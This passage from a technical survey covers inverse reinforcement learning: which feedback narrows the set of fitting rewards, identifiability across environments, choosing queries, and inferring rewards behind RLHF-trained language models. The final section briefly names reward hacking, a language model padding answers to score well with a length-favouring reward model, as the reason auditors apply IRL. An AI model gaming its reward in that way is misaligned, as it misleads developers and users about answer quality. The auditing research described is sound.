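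If the feasible set is rich enough, even the policy with the best worst case performs poorly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, where one reward function is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other is the reverse. The best worst-case policy alternates between the states and, without discounting, loses half the attainable value under either reward. Averaging the two rewards with equal weights doesn't help choose a policy, because both states then have a reward of 0.5 and every policy ties for best. That includes a policy that always stays in the first state, which gets no reward if the agent wanted the second.

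## Which kinds of feedback shrink the set of fitting rewards?

If the remaining ambiguity is unacceptable, the user can ask for more feedback. Some kinds of feedback rule out many rewards at once, while others soon stop ruling out any more.

### Feedback as a choice between behaviours

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost any feedback as a choice. The observer has to specify the person's options and the behaviour each one stands for. If the person chooses without error, the chosen behaviour must score at least as high as every other option. With a linear reward, each rejected option therefore gives one inequality of the form θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) ≥ 0.

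| Feedback | Preferred behaviour | Rejected behaviour | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | What the person did | Anything else they could have done from the same start | One per alternative |
| Comparison | The trajectory they picked | The other trajectory | One |
| Correction | The corrected trajectory | The robot's original trajectory | One |
| Emergency stop | Staying where the robot stopped | Carrying on as planned | One |

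The number of inequalities depends on which options the observer assumes the person had. Larian and colleagues use the versions in the table, where a correction shows only that the new behavior is better than what the robot was doing. Jeon and colleagues also describe a correction as a push on a robot arm, chosen from all the pushes the person could have given. Under that assumption, a single push gives many inequalities, but some of them will be false if the person only meant "better than before".

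### Why demonstrations lead at first and comparisons lead in the limit

Suppose the dispatcher values a parcel at 1.8 litres of fuel and has three routes from one depot: 10 parcels for 6 litres, 8 for 3, and 11 for 9. Subtracting the fuel used from the value of the parcels gives scores of 12, 11.4 and 10.8, so the dispatcher takes the first route. An observer who knows that using fuel lowers the score can infer from this one demonstration that a parcel is worth at least 1.5 litres, or the second route would be better, and at most 3, or the third would be. A comparison between two routes gives only one such limit.

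Watching the dispatcher take the first route again, however many times, leaves the range at 1.5 to 3 litres. A comparison between the other two routes, which the dispatcher never takes, lowers the upper limit to 2 litres, so all three comparisons together give a range of 1.5 to 2.

A correction that replaces the third route with the second would also give the limit of 2. But corrections can't compare routes from different depots. If a route from another depot delivers 11 parcels for 8 litres, the dispatcher prefers it to the second route, and this comparison raises the lower limit to 1.67.

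Larian and colleagues find the same pattern in a small grid world with two features. With five randomly chosen pieces of feedback, demonstrations leave the smallest volume of fitting rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback of one kind, comparisons leave the smallest volume, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

They prove three propositions about the unlimited case. If H is the set of weights that fit all possible feedback of a given kind, then

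H_comparison ⊊ H_demonstration, H_comparison ⊊ H_correction and H_comparison ⊊ H_stop,

and in each case H_comparison also has the smaller volume. The main step of the proof is that every inequality from the other three kinds of feedback is itself a comparison between two trajectories. Someone who has made every possible comparison has therefore supplied all of those inequalities too. The inclusion is strict if some further comparison excludes more rewards:

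- **Demonstrations** never rank two suboptimal trajectories against each other.
- **Corrections** never rank trajectories with different starting states, so the environment needs at least two of them.
- **Emergency stops** compare a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself, so each one involves only the features that appear along that trajectory.

The first proposition also holds only if comparisons can record ties, which the paper's definition leaves out. If two routes tied for best and the dispatcher used both, demonstrations of both would determine the value of a parcel exactly, whereas strict preferences might leave a range of possible values.

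The reversal did not appear in the experiment with 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, where demonstrations left the smallest volume at every count. With about 15 pieces or more, comparisons came close to demonstrations, while corrections and stops levelled off at larger volumes. A demonstration and a comparison each counted as one piece, although a demonstration usually takes more effort.

Random comparisons can also be a poor choice. In a second set of grid worlds, which contained lava, rewards learned from randomly selected stops led to lower regret than those learned from random comparisons. Stops tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava, but two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

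### What comparisons can identify in principle

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains unknown about the reward after unlimited comparisons, assuming that people judge a trajectory by its discounted total reward. For noisy comparisons, they use the softmax model with a known temperature.

| Comparisons | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between any pieces of trajectories | Rewards of impossible transitions |
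| Noisy, between whole trajectories from starting states | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free, between any pieces | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible transitions, and more in some environments |
| Error-free, between whole trajectories | At least the scale, shaping as above, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
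| Error-free, between gambles over whole trajectories | Exactly the scale, shaping as above, and rewards of unreachable transitions |

The feedback in the first row leaves no ambiguity about the reward for any step that can happen. The person compares a single step with an empty trajectory, in which nothing happens. With a temperature of 1, they prefer the step with probability 1/(1 + e^−r), where r is the step's reward, so this probability determines r. In the two-state world, a reward of 1 for moving from A to B gives 73 per cent, while the shaped reward of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. Comparisons of whole trajectories narrow down the reward less, because shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from each return, and this term cancels in the comparison if Φ is the same in every starting state.

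Error-free comparisons give only the order of outcomes, which may not be enough to identify the better action when outcomes are random. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example with a safe action that has a reward of 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to have a reward of w or −10. The risky action is better only if w is above 10. But a person ranks winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing for any positive w, so the ranking doesn't show which action is better. Asking the person to choose between the two actions would show this.

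Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. But they find that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity in a single environment, so combining them may help less than observing the agent in several environments.

### Do people judge by summed reward or by regret?

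Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. One two-step segment moves towards the goal and another moves away. Both have a total reward of −2, so someone who judged segments by total reward would be indifferent. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the first, and propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is the total return its actions lose compared with optimal ones. The first segment has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4 because the agent takes two steps away and needs two more to return.

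Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of equally long segments identify the set of optimal policies if people judge by regret. This holds with or without noise, and even if the observer does not know the discount factor. This is because segments with zero regret rank highest and contain exactly the optimal actions.

They prove that summed reward gives no such guarantee. Without discounting, adding a constant to every step changes the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the constant. But adding 2 would turn the penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, and the agent would then avoid the goal forever. Skalse and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about summed reward because they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, which reveal the constant.

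Because of how regret is defined, these judgments also provide less information about the reward itself. In the two-state world, the original and shaped rewards have the same shortfalls, so a person who judges by regret would give the same answers under both, whereas someone who judges by summed reward could distinguish them. Regret-based comparisons therefore leave the same shaping ambiguity as a noisy expert's behaviour, which is harmless in the same environment but can matter in a new one.

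To test whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game with known payoffs and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, so regret fits better, but both models leave a lot unexplained. Rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when the training set was small. With a tenth of the data or more, the rewards learned under either model always did.

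If people judge by regret but the observer assumes they judge by summed reward, the observer infers a reward for each step equal to minus that step's shortfall, up to a constant. If the constant is zero, this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one in the original environment, so the observer may not notice the mistake until the environment changes.

### What imperfect experts add

An optimal expert shows which behaviour is best but not how much worse the alternatives are. An imperfect expert can help with that if the observer knows a limit on how much return it loses. Suppose one expert in the two-state world always goes to B and is optimal, while another always goes to A and loses at most 5. With γ = 0.9, the second expert loses 10(r_B − r_A), so the two together imply

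0 ≤ r_B − r_A ≤ 0.5.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* studies the setting where the observer sees an optimal expert as well as imperfect ones. If d_E and d_k are the occupancy measures of the optimal expert and the k-th imperfect expert, limiting the difference in their expected returns to ε_k adds the linear constraint r·(d_E − d_k) ≤ ε_k. This constraint excludes rewards that make the difference too large, whereas a margin excludes rewards that make it too small. The zero reward still fits because it makes the difference zero.

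Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert and rely only on each demonstrator's declared limit. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can never grow. Provided the declared limits are true, it also never loses the true reward. It shrinks strictly if and only if

ε_new < max over r in F of [J*(r) − J_new(r)],

where F is the current set. In words, some reward still in the set must make the new demonstrator look worse than its declared limit allows.

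A simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary for the set to shrink. If earlier demonstrators have visited N state-action pairs and the new one spends a discounted share α of its time on other pairs, the condition is ε_new < α/N. Kim and colleagues prove this with a reward of 1/N on each of the N pairs and 0 elsewhere. Under this reward, all earlier demonstrators are optimal, but the new one falls short of optimal by α/N. The condition is hard to meet in a large environment. With 50 visited pairs and α = 0.2, ε_new must be below 0.004, on a scale where all rewards sum to 1.

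Several imperfect demonstrators can sometimes identify the reward exactly. Suppose a task has three separate yes-or-no decisions, "yes" gains 1/3 over "no" in each, and the observer knows only that the absolute values of the three gains sum to 1. Three demonstrators each get a different decision wrong, and each is known to lose at most 1/3 compared with the best possible answers. Under any candidate reward, a demonstrator loses the gain it missed by answering "no", if that gain is positive, plus the absolute value of any negative gain from its two "yes" answers. The three losses sum to at most 1, and this sum counts each positive gain once and the absolute value of each negative gain twice. Since the absolute values already sum to 1 when counted once, no gain can be negative. Each gain is then at most 1/3, so all three must equal 1/3.

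The same approach fails with two decisions and two demonstrators who each get one wrong. If the true gains are 1/2 and both limits are 1/2, gains of −1/2 for both decisions fit equally well. Looser limits would also return wrong rewards to the set in the three-decision case.

Kim and colleagues give two general guarantees for the largest amount that the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward in the set. The first says that this loss is at most

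‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, d is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and ε is the same weighted average of their limits. (They scale occupancy measures to sum to 1.) This helps if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low average limit.

The second guarantee is meant for demonstrators who are individually poor but cover different parts of the task. For any wrong reward r,

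loss of demonstrator k = loss of the optimal policy + r·(d* − d_k),

so demonstrator k excludes r if the right-hand side exceeds its limit. To guarantee a loss of at most δ, the theorem requires, for every reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, a demonstrator whose limit is nearly tight under some reward that makes the optimal policy best. That demonstrator must also fall further behind the optimal policy under the wrong reward than under this reference reward.

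This condition is so strict that the guarantee may be of little use. It implies that the truly optimal policy must still outperform some demonstrator under each of those wrong rewards. It cannot do so if a reward is positive only for an action it never takes, because it then earns nothing. In the two-state world, starting from A, a reward of 1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else rules out any guarantee below 1, the largest possible loss. The demonstrators' constraints may still exclude this reward, but the theorem does not show that they do.

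The experiments are better evidence that coverage helps. One used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy lost under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
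| Each knows a different single shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The twentieth demonstrator is optimal in the first case, but the feasible-set method still improves greatly in the second, where no demonstrator is optimal. The maximum-entropy method fits one reward to all the data and tends to give frequent actions a high reward, even when most demonstrators are wrong. Coverage also helped in the stricter language-model test, where each demonstrator knew only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred the optimal answer in 63.7 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five.

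### Choosing the next question

An observer who can choose the questions need not rely on random ones. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe a rule from earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues (2017). The observer keeps a probability distribution over the weights and looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

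min {E[1 − P(first preferred | θ)], E[1 − P(second preferred | θ)]},

where E averages over the current distribution. Each term is the expected volume removed by one of the two possible answers, so the rule protects against the less informative answer. If people never make mistakes, the best question is one that splits the distribution in half.

The rule has a flaw when answers are noisy. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the two terms do too, and their minimum can't exceed 1/2. Comparing a trajectory with itself scores exactly 1/2, because the person picks each copy half the time whatever the weights are. No other question can score higher than this one, even though its answer reveals nothing about the weights. Palan and colleagues also give an approximation, P ≈ min(1, exp(θ·(φ₁ − φ₂))), which avoids the problem because it gives both copies a probability of 1, so the self-comparison scores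 0.

Expected information gain avoids the flaw without an approximation. Jeon and colleagues use it to choose between kinds of feedback, and it works for individual questions too:

gain = E[log(P(answer | θ) / P(answer))],

where P(answer) is the probability of the answer averaged over the current distribution. In a self-comparison the answer does not depend on the weights, so the ratio is 1 and the gain is 0.

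Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 litres to the dispatcher, and the observer asks whether three more parcels are worth six more litres. The score difference is −3 or 3. At a temperature of 1, the dispatcher answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. Either answer removes an expected volume of 1/2, as it would if the question compared an option with itself, but the expected information gain is 0.72 bits out of a possible 1.

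In experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information early on, and that comparisons became better once the observer roughly knew the reward. DemPref, a method from Palan and colleagues, uses the same order. It forms an initial distribution over rewards from demonstrations, then asks the person to rank new trajectories alongside the demonstration. In a study with 15 people and a robot arm, participants rated the robot as more successful at learning what they wanted with DemPref than with a standard IRL method.

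### Language as a constraint

Instructions fit the same framework. Jeon and colleagues interpret "avoid the rug" as the set of all trajectories that stay off the rug. A fitting reward function must give these trajectories an average reward at least as high as the average for any other instruction the person could have given. The inference therefore depends on which other instructions were available. For example, "do not go into the water" is consistent with not moving at all, but a person who wanted that would probably have said "stay still".

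A statement about which features matter can exclude far more rewards than a comparison can. When no two routes differed in driving time, the feasible set was infinitely wide along the driving-time weight. If the dispatcher says driving time does not matter, the observer can set that weight to zero, which reduces the width to zero. But if the dispatcher only meant that time matters very little, the set no longer contains the true reward.

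## Can observing the same agent in several environments identify its reward?

Feedback can only concern outcomes that the environment can produce. If every route from the dispatcher's depot takes equally long to drive, no amount of feedback from that depot can show how heavily the reward penalizes an hour of driving. A single comparison could show this at a depot whose routes differ in driving time.

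Larian and colleagues prove this for linear rewards. Let V₁ be the span of the feature differences between trajectories in environment M₁, which is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding those differences. Suppose a second environment, M₂, has the same features and the same true weights θ*, but also has a feature difference z outside V₁. Then some weights fit unlimited feedback from M₁ but contradict feedback from M₂.

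To prove this, let u be the part of z perpendicular to V₁. Since u is perpendicular to every feature difference in M₁, the weights θ* + cu give every comparison there the same score difference as θ*, for any number c. In M₂, the score difference for z changes by c‖u‖², so a large enough c with the right sign reverses the true preference. For the dispatcher, adding cu changes only the driving-time weight.

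A second environment can help even when it adds nothing to the span. For instance, comparison with a route from another depot narrowed the range of possible values for a parcel, although that route also differed only in parcels and fuel.

### Building environments for an optimal agent

Amin and Singh show how quickly an observer can remove this ambiguity by designing the environments. They assume that the agent is exactly optimal, that it earns its reward for arriving in a state, and that the observer can set any transition probabilities.

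The observer first runs a knockout tournament to find the agent's favourite state. In each pair of states, the agent can stay or move to the other one, and its choice shows which it values more. With d states, one environment holds d/2 pairs, so about log₂ d environments are enough to find the favourite. A similar tournament finds the agent's least favourite state.

Suppose the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. In every other state s, the agent chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability p, or otherwise to the worst. If it stays, R(s) is at least p, and if it gambles, R(s) is at most p. Each choice lets the observer halve the range of possible values for R(s), and one environment can do this for all states at once. The number of environments therefore grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of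 states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 are enough.

In practice, observers usually have a limited choice of environments. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to remove the most volume from the feasible set, however the agent behaves. If the best strategy is guaranteed to remove a volume W with n environments, the greedy rule removes at least W − ε with n ln(W/ε) environments.

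One experiment tested an approximate version in 10 by 10 mazes where the observer could place the walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the largest error for any cell was above 5, even for the best of many mazes and settings. After 25 mazes, this error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

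### Limiting the number of surprises

An assistant working for a person may not be able to choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh suppose that the person's reward in each task is θ* + R, where θ* is unknown and the same in every task, and R is known and specific to the task. For a driver, θ* might describe courtesy to other road users and R might reward parking in a particular space. The assistant proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value would be more than ε below the optimum, the person is surprised and demonstrates an optimal policy.

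The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and acts as if its centre c were correct. Let x list the share of discounted time that the proposed policy spends in each state, and x* the same for the demonstrated policy. A surprise means that (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε. The assistant proposed x because (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting gives

(θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

Because R cancels, the assistant can combine what it learns from different tasks. It discards the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c)·(x* − x) is negative and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the rest. By a standard result, this multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of weights.

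The volume cannot keep shrinking forever. Any discarded θ satisfies (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) > ε, and the absolute entries of x* − x sum to at most 2, so at least one entry of θ is more than ε/2 away from the true value. Weights closer to θ* than that always survive. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, the survivors contain a ball of radius ε/4, while the first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. The volume can therefore fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d, and the number of surprises is at most

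2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

With ten weights and ε = 0.1, each surprise removes at least 4.4 per cent of the volume, and there can be at most about 1,065 surprises. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, the worst-case number of surprises grows at least as fast as d·log(1/ε).

The assistant can satisfy the bound without learning θ*. If the same task keeps coming up, it can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more. If the assistant may choose the tasks, it can find θ* by binary search, with a number of demonstrations that grows only as log(1/ε). Because the units of R are known, this also determines the scale of θ*, so only an additive constant stays unknown.

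### Two environments and a noisy agent

If the agent follows the maximum-entropy model with a known temperature α, its choices give equations rather than inequalities, so two environments can be enough. In each one, the reward equals α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], with one unknown value v(s) per state. If the agent has the same reward in both environments, the two expressions must be equal:

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = α log(π₂(a | s)/π₁(a | s)).

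With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. It always has at least one degree of freedom, because adding 1 to every v₁ and (1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂) to every v₂ leaves the left side unchanged. This corresponds to adding a constant to the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if there is no other degree of freedom, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant.

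In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test that is easy to run. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The matrix depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so the observer can check its rank before observing any behavior.

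The two-state world shows how the second environment helps. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, two of the rewards that fitted an agent choosing B 88 per cent of the time were:

- 2 for any move into B and 0 for any move into A
- 11 for moving from A to B, 1 for staying in B, −10 for moving from B to A and 0 for staying in A.

If the agent's discount factor is now 0.5, it still chooses B 88 per cent of the time under the simple reward, because no choice limits later choices. The other reward is the simple one plus 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = 0. At the new discount factor, only 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) counts as shaping. The remaining 0.4Φ(s′) is a bonus of 4 for every arrival in B, so the agent acts as if r_B were 6 and chooses B 99.8 per cent of the time.

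An observer who sees 88 and 99.8 per cent, from both states, can work backwards. The log-odds of choosing B are 2 and 6. In each environment they equal r(s, B) − r(s, A) + γD, where r(s, B) is the reward for moving from s to B and D = v(B) − v(A). Because the agent chooses B equally often from A and from B, the formula for the reward also gives D = r(B, B) − r(A, B), so D is the same in both environments. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

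2 − 6 = (0.9 − 0.5)D, so D = −10.

So r(s, B) − r(s, A) = 2 + 9 = 11 in both states. Setting the reward for staying in A to 0 then gives 11, 1, −10 and 0.

Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 would also pass the rank test, but the observer would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.4. An error of 0.05 in the difference between the log-odds would then cause an error of 5 in D, rather than 0.125. Cao and colleagues therefore point out that the system also needs to be well conditioned. When the transition probabilities are estimated, Rolland and colleagues' stricter test requires the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error.

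An observer can rarely lower an agent's discount factor γ, but may be able to end the task at random, to similar effect. If the task has a 4/9 chance of stopping after each step, with no reward afterwards, an agent with γ = 0.9 gives the next step's reward a weight of 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

Changing the discount factor is not always enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in one environment identify the reward if and only if a single policy there would identify a reward known to depend only on the state. This condition fails for the person who alternates between offices and cafés, because adding 1 to the reward of both offices changes none of their choices, however patient they are. The observer needs a different environment, where the person has to choose between an office and a café.

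In all 100 trials with random environments of 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the rank of 35 required to identify the reward. In a grid with 100 cells, observing the agent in two versions, one with a 20 per cent chance of a random move and one with a 40 per cent chance, was enough to identify its reward.

### Transfer without full identification

Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot influence and which depends only on the previous day's weather. A bonus for every sunny day then doesn't change the agent's decisions in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that any variable of this kind prevents identification, even if its probabilities differ between environments.

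The sunshine bonus does no harm, because it affects no decision. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask a weaker question, whether every reward that fits environments 1 and 2 gives the right policy in environment 3. This is true if and only if adding the third environment's equations increases the rank by exactly n. The third environment adds n unknowns, the values v₃, so if the rank increases by n, the new equations determine only those values and leave the reward as ambiguous as before. Watching an expert in environment 3 would then reveal nothing new, because all the remaining rewards already predict the same behaviour there.

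This was tested in a grid world with 400 states, where wind pushes the agent around. Adding experts observed under different wind probabilities reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth expert, but not beyond. The recovered reward was still not the true one, but it gave the optimal policy under new wind probabilities.

Another test used a standard economic model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed. Observing the firm in two environments, where productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, was still enough to predict its behaviour when the standard deviation was 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, based on sales, capital and investment, the observer could recover it exactly, including the constant.

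### Teaching across environments

Larian and colleagues approach the problem from the side of a teacher who knows the true reward and wants a learner to infer it from little feedback. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), starts by listing every distinct inequality that feedback in the training environments could produce. It then works in two stages:

1. Add environments one at a time, always choosing the one that offers the most inequalities not yet on offer, until the chosen environments offer all of them.
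2. Within those environments, add pieces of feedback by the same rule until the feedback includes every inequality.

The experiments tested HSCOT in a 6 by 6 grid world and in LavaMiniGrid, a grid with lava and four features: distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava and a penalty per step. Each domain had 50 environments with the same true reward but different layouts, 10 of them held out for testing. The procedure was repeated with 10 random seeds. The comparison method spread the same number of pieces of feedback at random over the training environments. With both methods, the learner then inferred a reward by maximising the margin.

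On the held-out environments, HSCOT's regret was zero in the grid world and close to zero in LavaMiniGrid for all four kinds of feedback. Random teaching left higher regret in both. HSCOT covered all of the inequality constraints, as it is designed to do, while random teaching covered only a small fraction. The table shows the average number of environments each method used.

| Feedback | Grid world, HSCOT | Grid world, random | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, random |
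|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

HSCOT used only slightly fewer environments, so most of its advantage must come from which environments and feedback it chose. The experiment does not show how much each choice contributed. The teacher also knows the true reward, an advantage that an observer trying to discover it would not have.

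### Choosing the next environment without knowing the reward

An observer can still use the current uncertainty about the reward to choose where to watch next. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment they find the policy with the smallest expected loss, then choose the environment where that loss is largest:

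max over environments of min over π of E[J*(r) − J(π; r)].

Suppose the observer knows that r_A = 0 and r_B = 1, and thinks r_C is equally likely to be 3 or −1. If the door to C is locked, going to B is certainly best, so the loss is 0. If all three states are available, the best reward per step is 3 or 1, an average of 2. But B and C each have an expected reward of only 1, so the loss is 2 − 1 = 1. With only A and C available, the loss is 0.5. The rule therefore selects the environment with all three states.

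This rule ignores uncertainty that could not affect a decision in any available environment. It also avoids mazes with no way out, because every policy does about equally badly in them. In a test with three goals and several strips of lava, demonstrations in three mazes chosen this way revealed all the goals and most of the lava, while repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal.

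Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested an approximate version, based on adversarial IRL, in a continuous maze and three simulated robot tasks. All methods received 50 demonstrations. The table shows average scores in 10 test environments where the observer had never seen the expert. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
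|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

In the robot tasks, observing the expert in several environments worked better than observing it in one, even when the observer picked the environments at random. Choosing them carefully helped in the maze and in Swimmer, but not in Hopper or HalfCheetah, where the differences were within sampling error. In Swimmer, an imitator that copied the expert's actions scored 130, so inferring a reward was unnecessary there.

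Other methods choose environments by how informative they should be. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues) does this for observed behaviour, and *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does it for comparisons. CRED samples several possible reward weights, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair whose comparison should be most informative. It repeats this in many imagined environments, for instance with a different surface on some of the roads, and asks a person to compare the most informative pair overall. The person only judges pictures of the routes, so nobody has to build the environment.

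Tung and colleagues ran a study in which 25 people each answered six questions per task and method. Participants were told what to prefer so that the learned rewards could be checked. For a robot arm moving over a table, the median correlation with the true reward was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 for a method that stayed in one environment. For a delivery robot, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. The differences between CRED and the other methods were all statistically significant, except the difference from random trajectories on the robot arm task.

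### If the agent does not adapt, or its reward changes

Combining behaviour from several environments requires assuming that the agent has the same reward in all of them, that the observer knows their transition probabilities and discount factors, and that the agent adapts its policy to each one. Rolland and colleagues note that the observer can also watch a single agent in an environment that changes over time, as long as the agent adapts to the changes.

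If any of these assumptions fails in the two-state world, the observer can get a wrong answer without any warning. Suppose the true rewards are 11, 1, −10 and 0, but the agent keeps behaving as before when the discount factor falls to 0.5. The observer sees 88 per cent both times, calculates D = 0 and concludes that the agent gets 2 for any move into B. Now suppose the agent does get 2 for any move into B at first, but this reward, r_B, rises to 6 between the observations because the agent has become hungrier. The observer sees 88 and 99.8 per cent and infers 11, 1, −10 and 0. An observer who saw the same figures but mistook a discount factor of 0.5 for 0.7 would calculate D = −20.

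Larger environments offer some protection because they usually give more equations than the observer needs. If the system passes the rank test, nk equations determine 2n − 1 quantities, which leaves n(k − 2) + 1 equations as checks. A grid with 100 cells and four actions has 201 such checks. If the equations disagree by more than sampling error can explain, at least one assumption is false, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

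## Does extra weight on hard cases make a language model's inferred reward less ambiguous?

The agents so far have acted in worlds small enough to describe in full, but researchers also try to infer the rewards behind language models, whose actions are pieces of text. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

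The reward model is usually private, and even people with access to it may struggle to tell what it rewards. If it favours long answers, the language model may learn to pad its answers instead of improving them, a fault known as reward hacking. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies IRL to the trained language model, so that an auditor can look for such faults in the inferred reward.

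### Turning outputs into preferences

An auditor with versions of a model from before and after RLHF can give both the same prompt and treat the later version's completion as preferred. The prompt is the state, the completion is the action, and the episode then ends. Because there is no next state, reward shaping can only add the same constant to the rewards of all completions of a given prompt.

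RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and a coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. If training reaches the optimum, the probability of completion o after prompt p is

π_after(o | p) = π_before(o | p) exp(R(p, o)/β) / Z(p),

where Z(p) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logs gives

R(p, o) = β log(π_after(o | p)/π_before(o | p)) + β log Z(p).

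The last term is the same for every completion of a prompt, so the data leave one number per prompt undetermined, just as the maximum-entropy model left one per state. If β is unknown, the data don't determine the scale of the reward either.

Suppose a prompt has only two completions, a polite one with reward 1 and a rude one with reward 0. The earlier model writes each half the time, and β = 1, so the later model writes the polite one 73 per cent of the time. The auditor samples one completion from each model and keeps the pairs that differ. In 27 per cent of these pairs, the later model wrote the rude completion, so it is wrongly labelled as preferred even though training worked perfectly. The maximum-entropy model allows for this, because log(0.73/0.27) = 1 is the difference in reward. A maximum-margin method treats every such pair as an error to correct.

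Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, build on the same formula. They mix one completion from the later model with several from the earlier one and train a network to identify the later model's completion. Z(p) cancels in this comparison, so they do not need to compute it. The recovered scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher in every setting they tested. They acknowledge that other rewards would fit too, and aim only for one that explains how RLHF changed the model.

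Joselowitz and colleagues use a margin method. Their loss is −x when x, the preferred completion's reward minus the other's, is positive, and −2x when x is negative. A wrongly ordered pair therefore raises the loss twice as much as a pair correctly ordered by the same margin lowers it. As written, this loss has no minimum. Doubling the weights doubles the loss, so once it is negative it can fall without limit, and the size of the learned reward depends on when training stops.

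The test of the method used two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that had been trained to avoid toxic language. The true reward came from a toxicity classifier, so the inferred rewards could be checked against it. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84 and 89 per cent. Each inferred reward was then used to train the original model again, and the resulting model was tested for how likely it was to write toxic text.

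| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the true reward | RLHF with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The match is close for both models, but the original training had changed the larger one so little that there was not much to reproduce.

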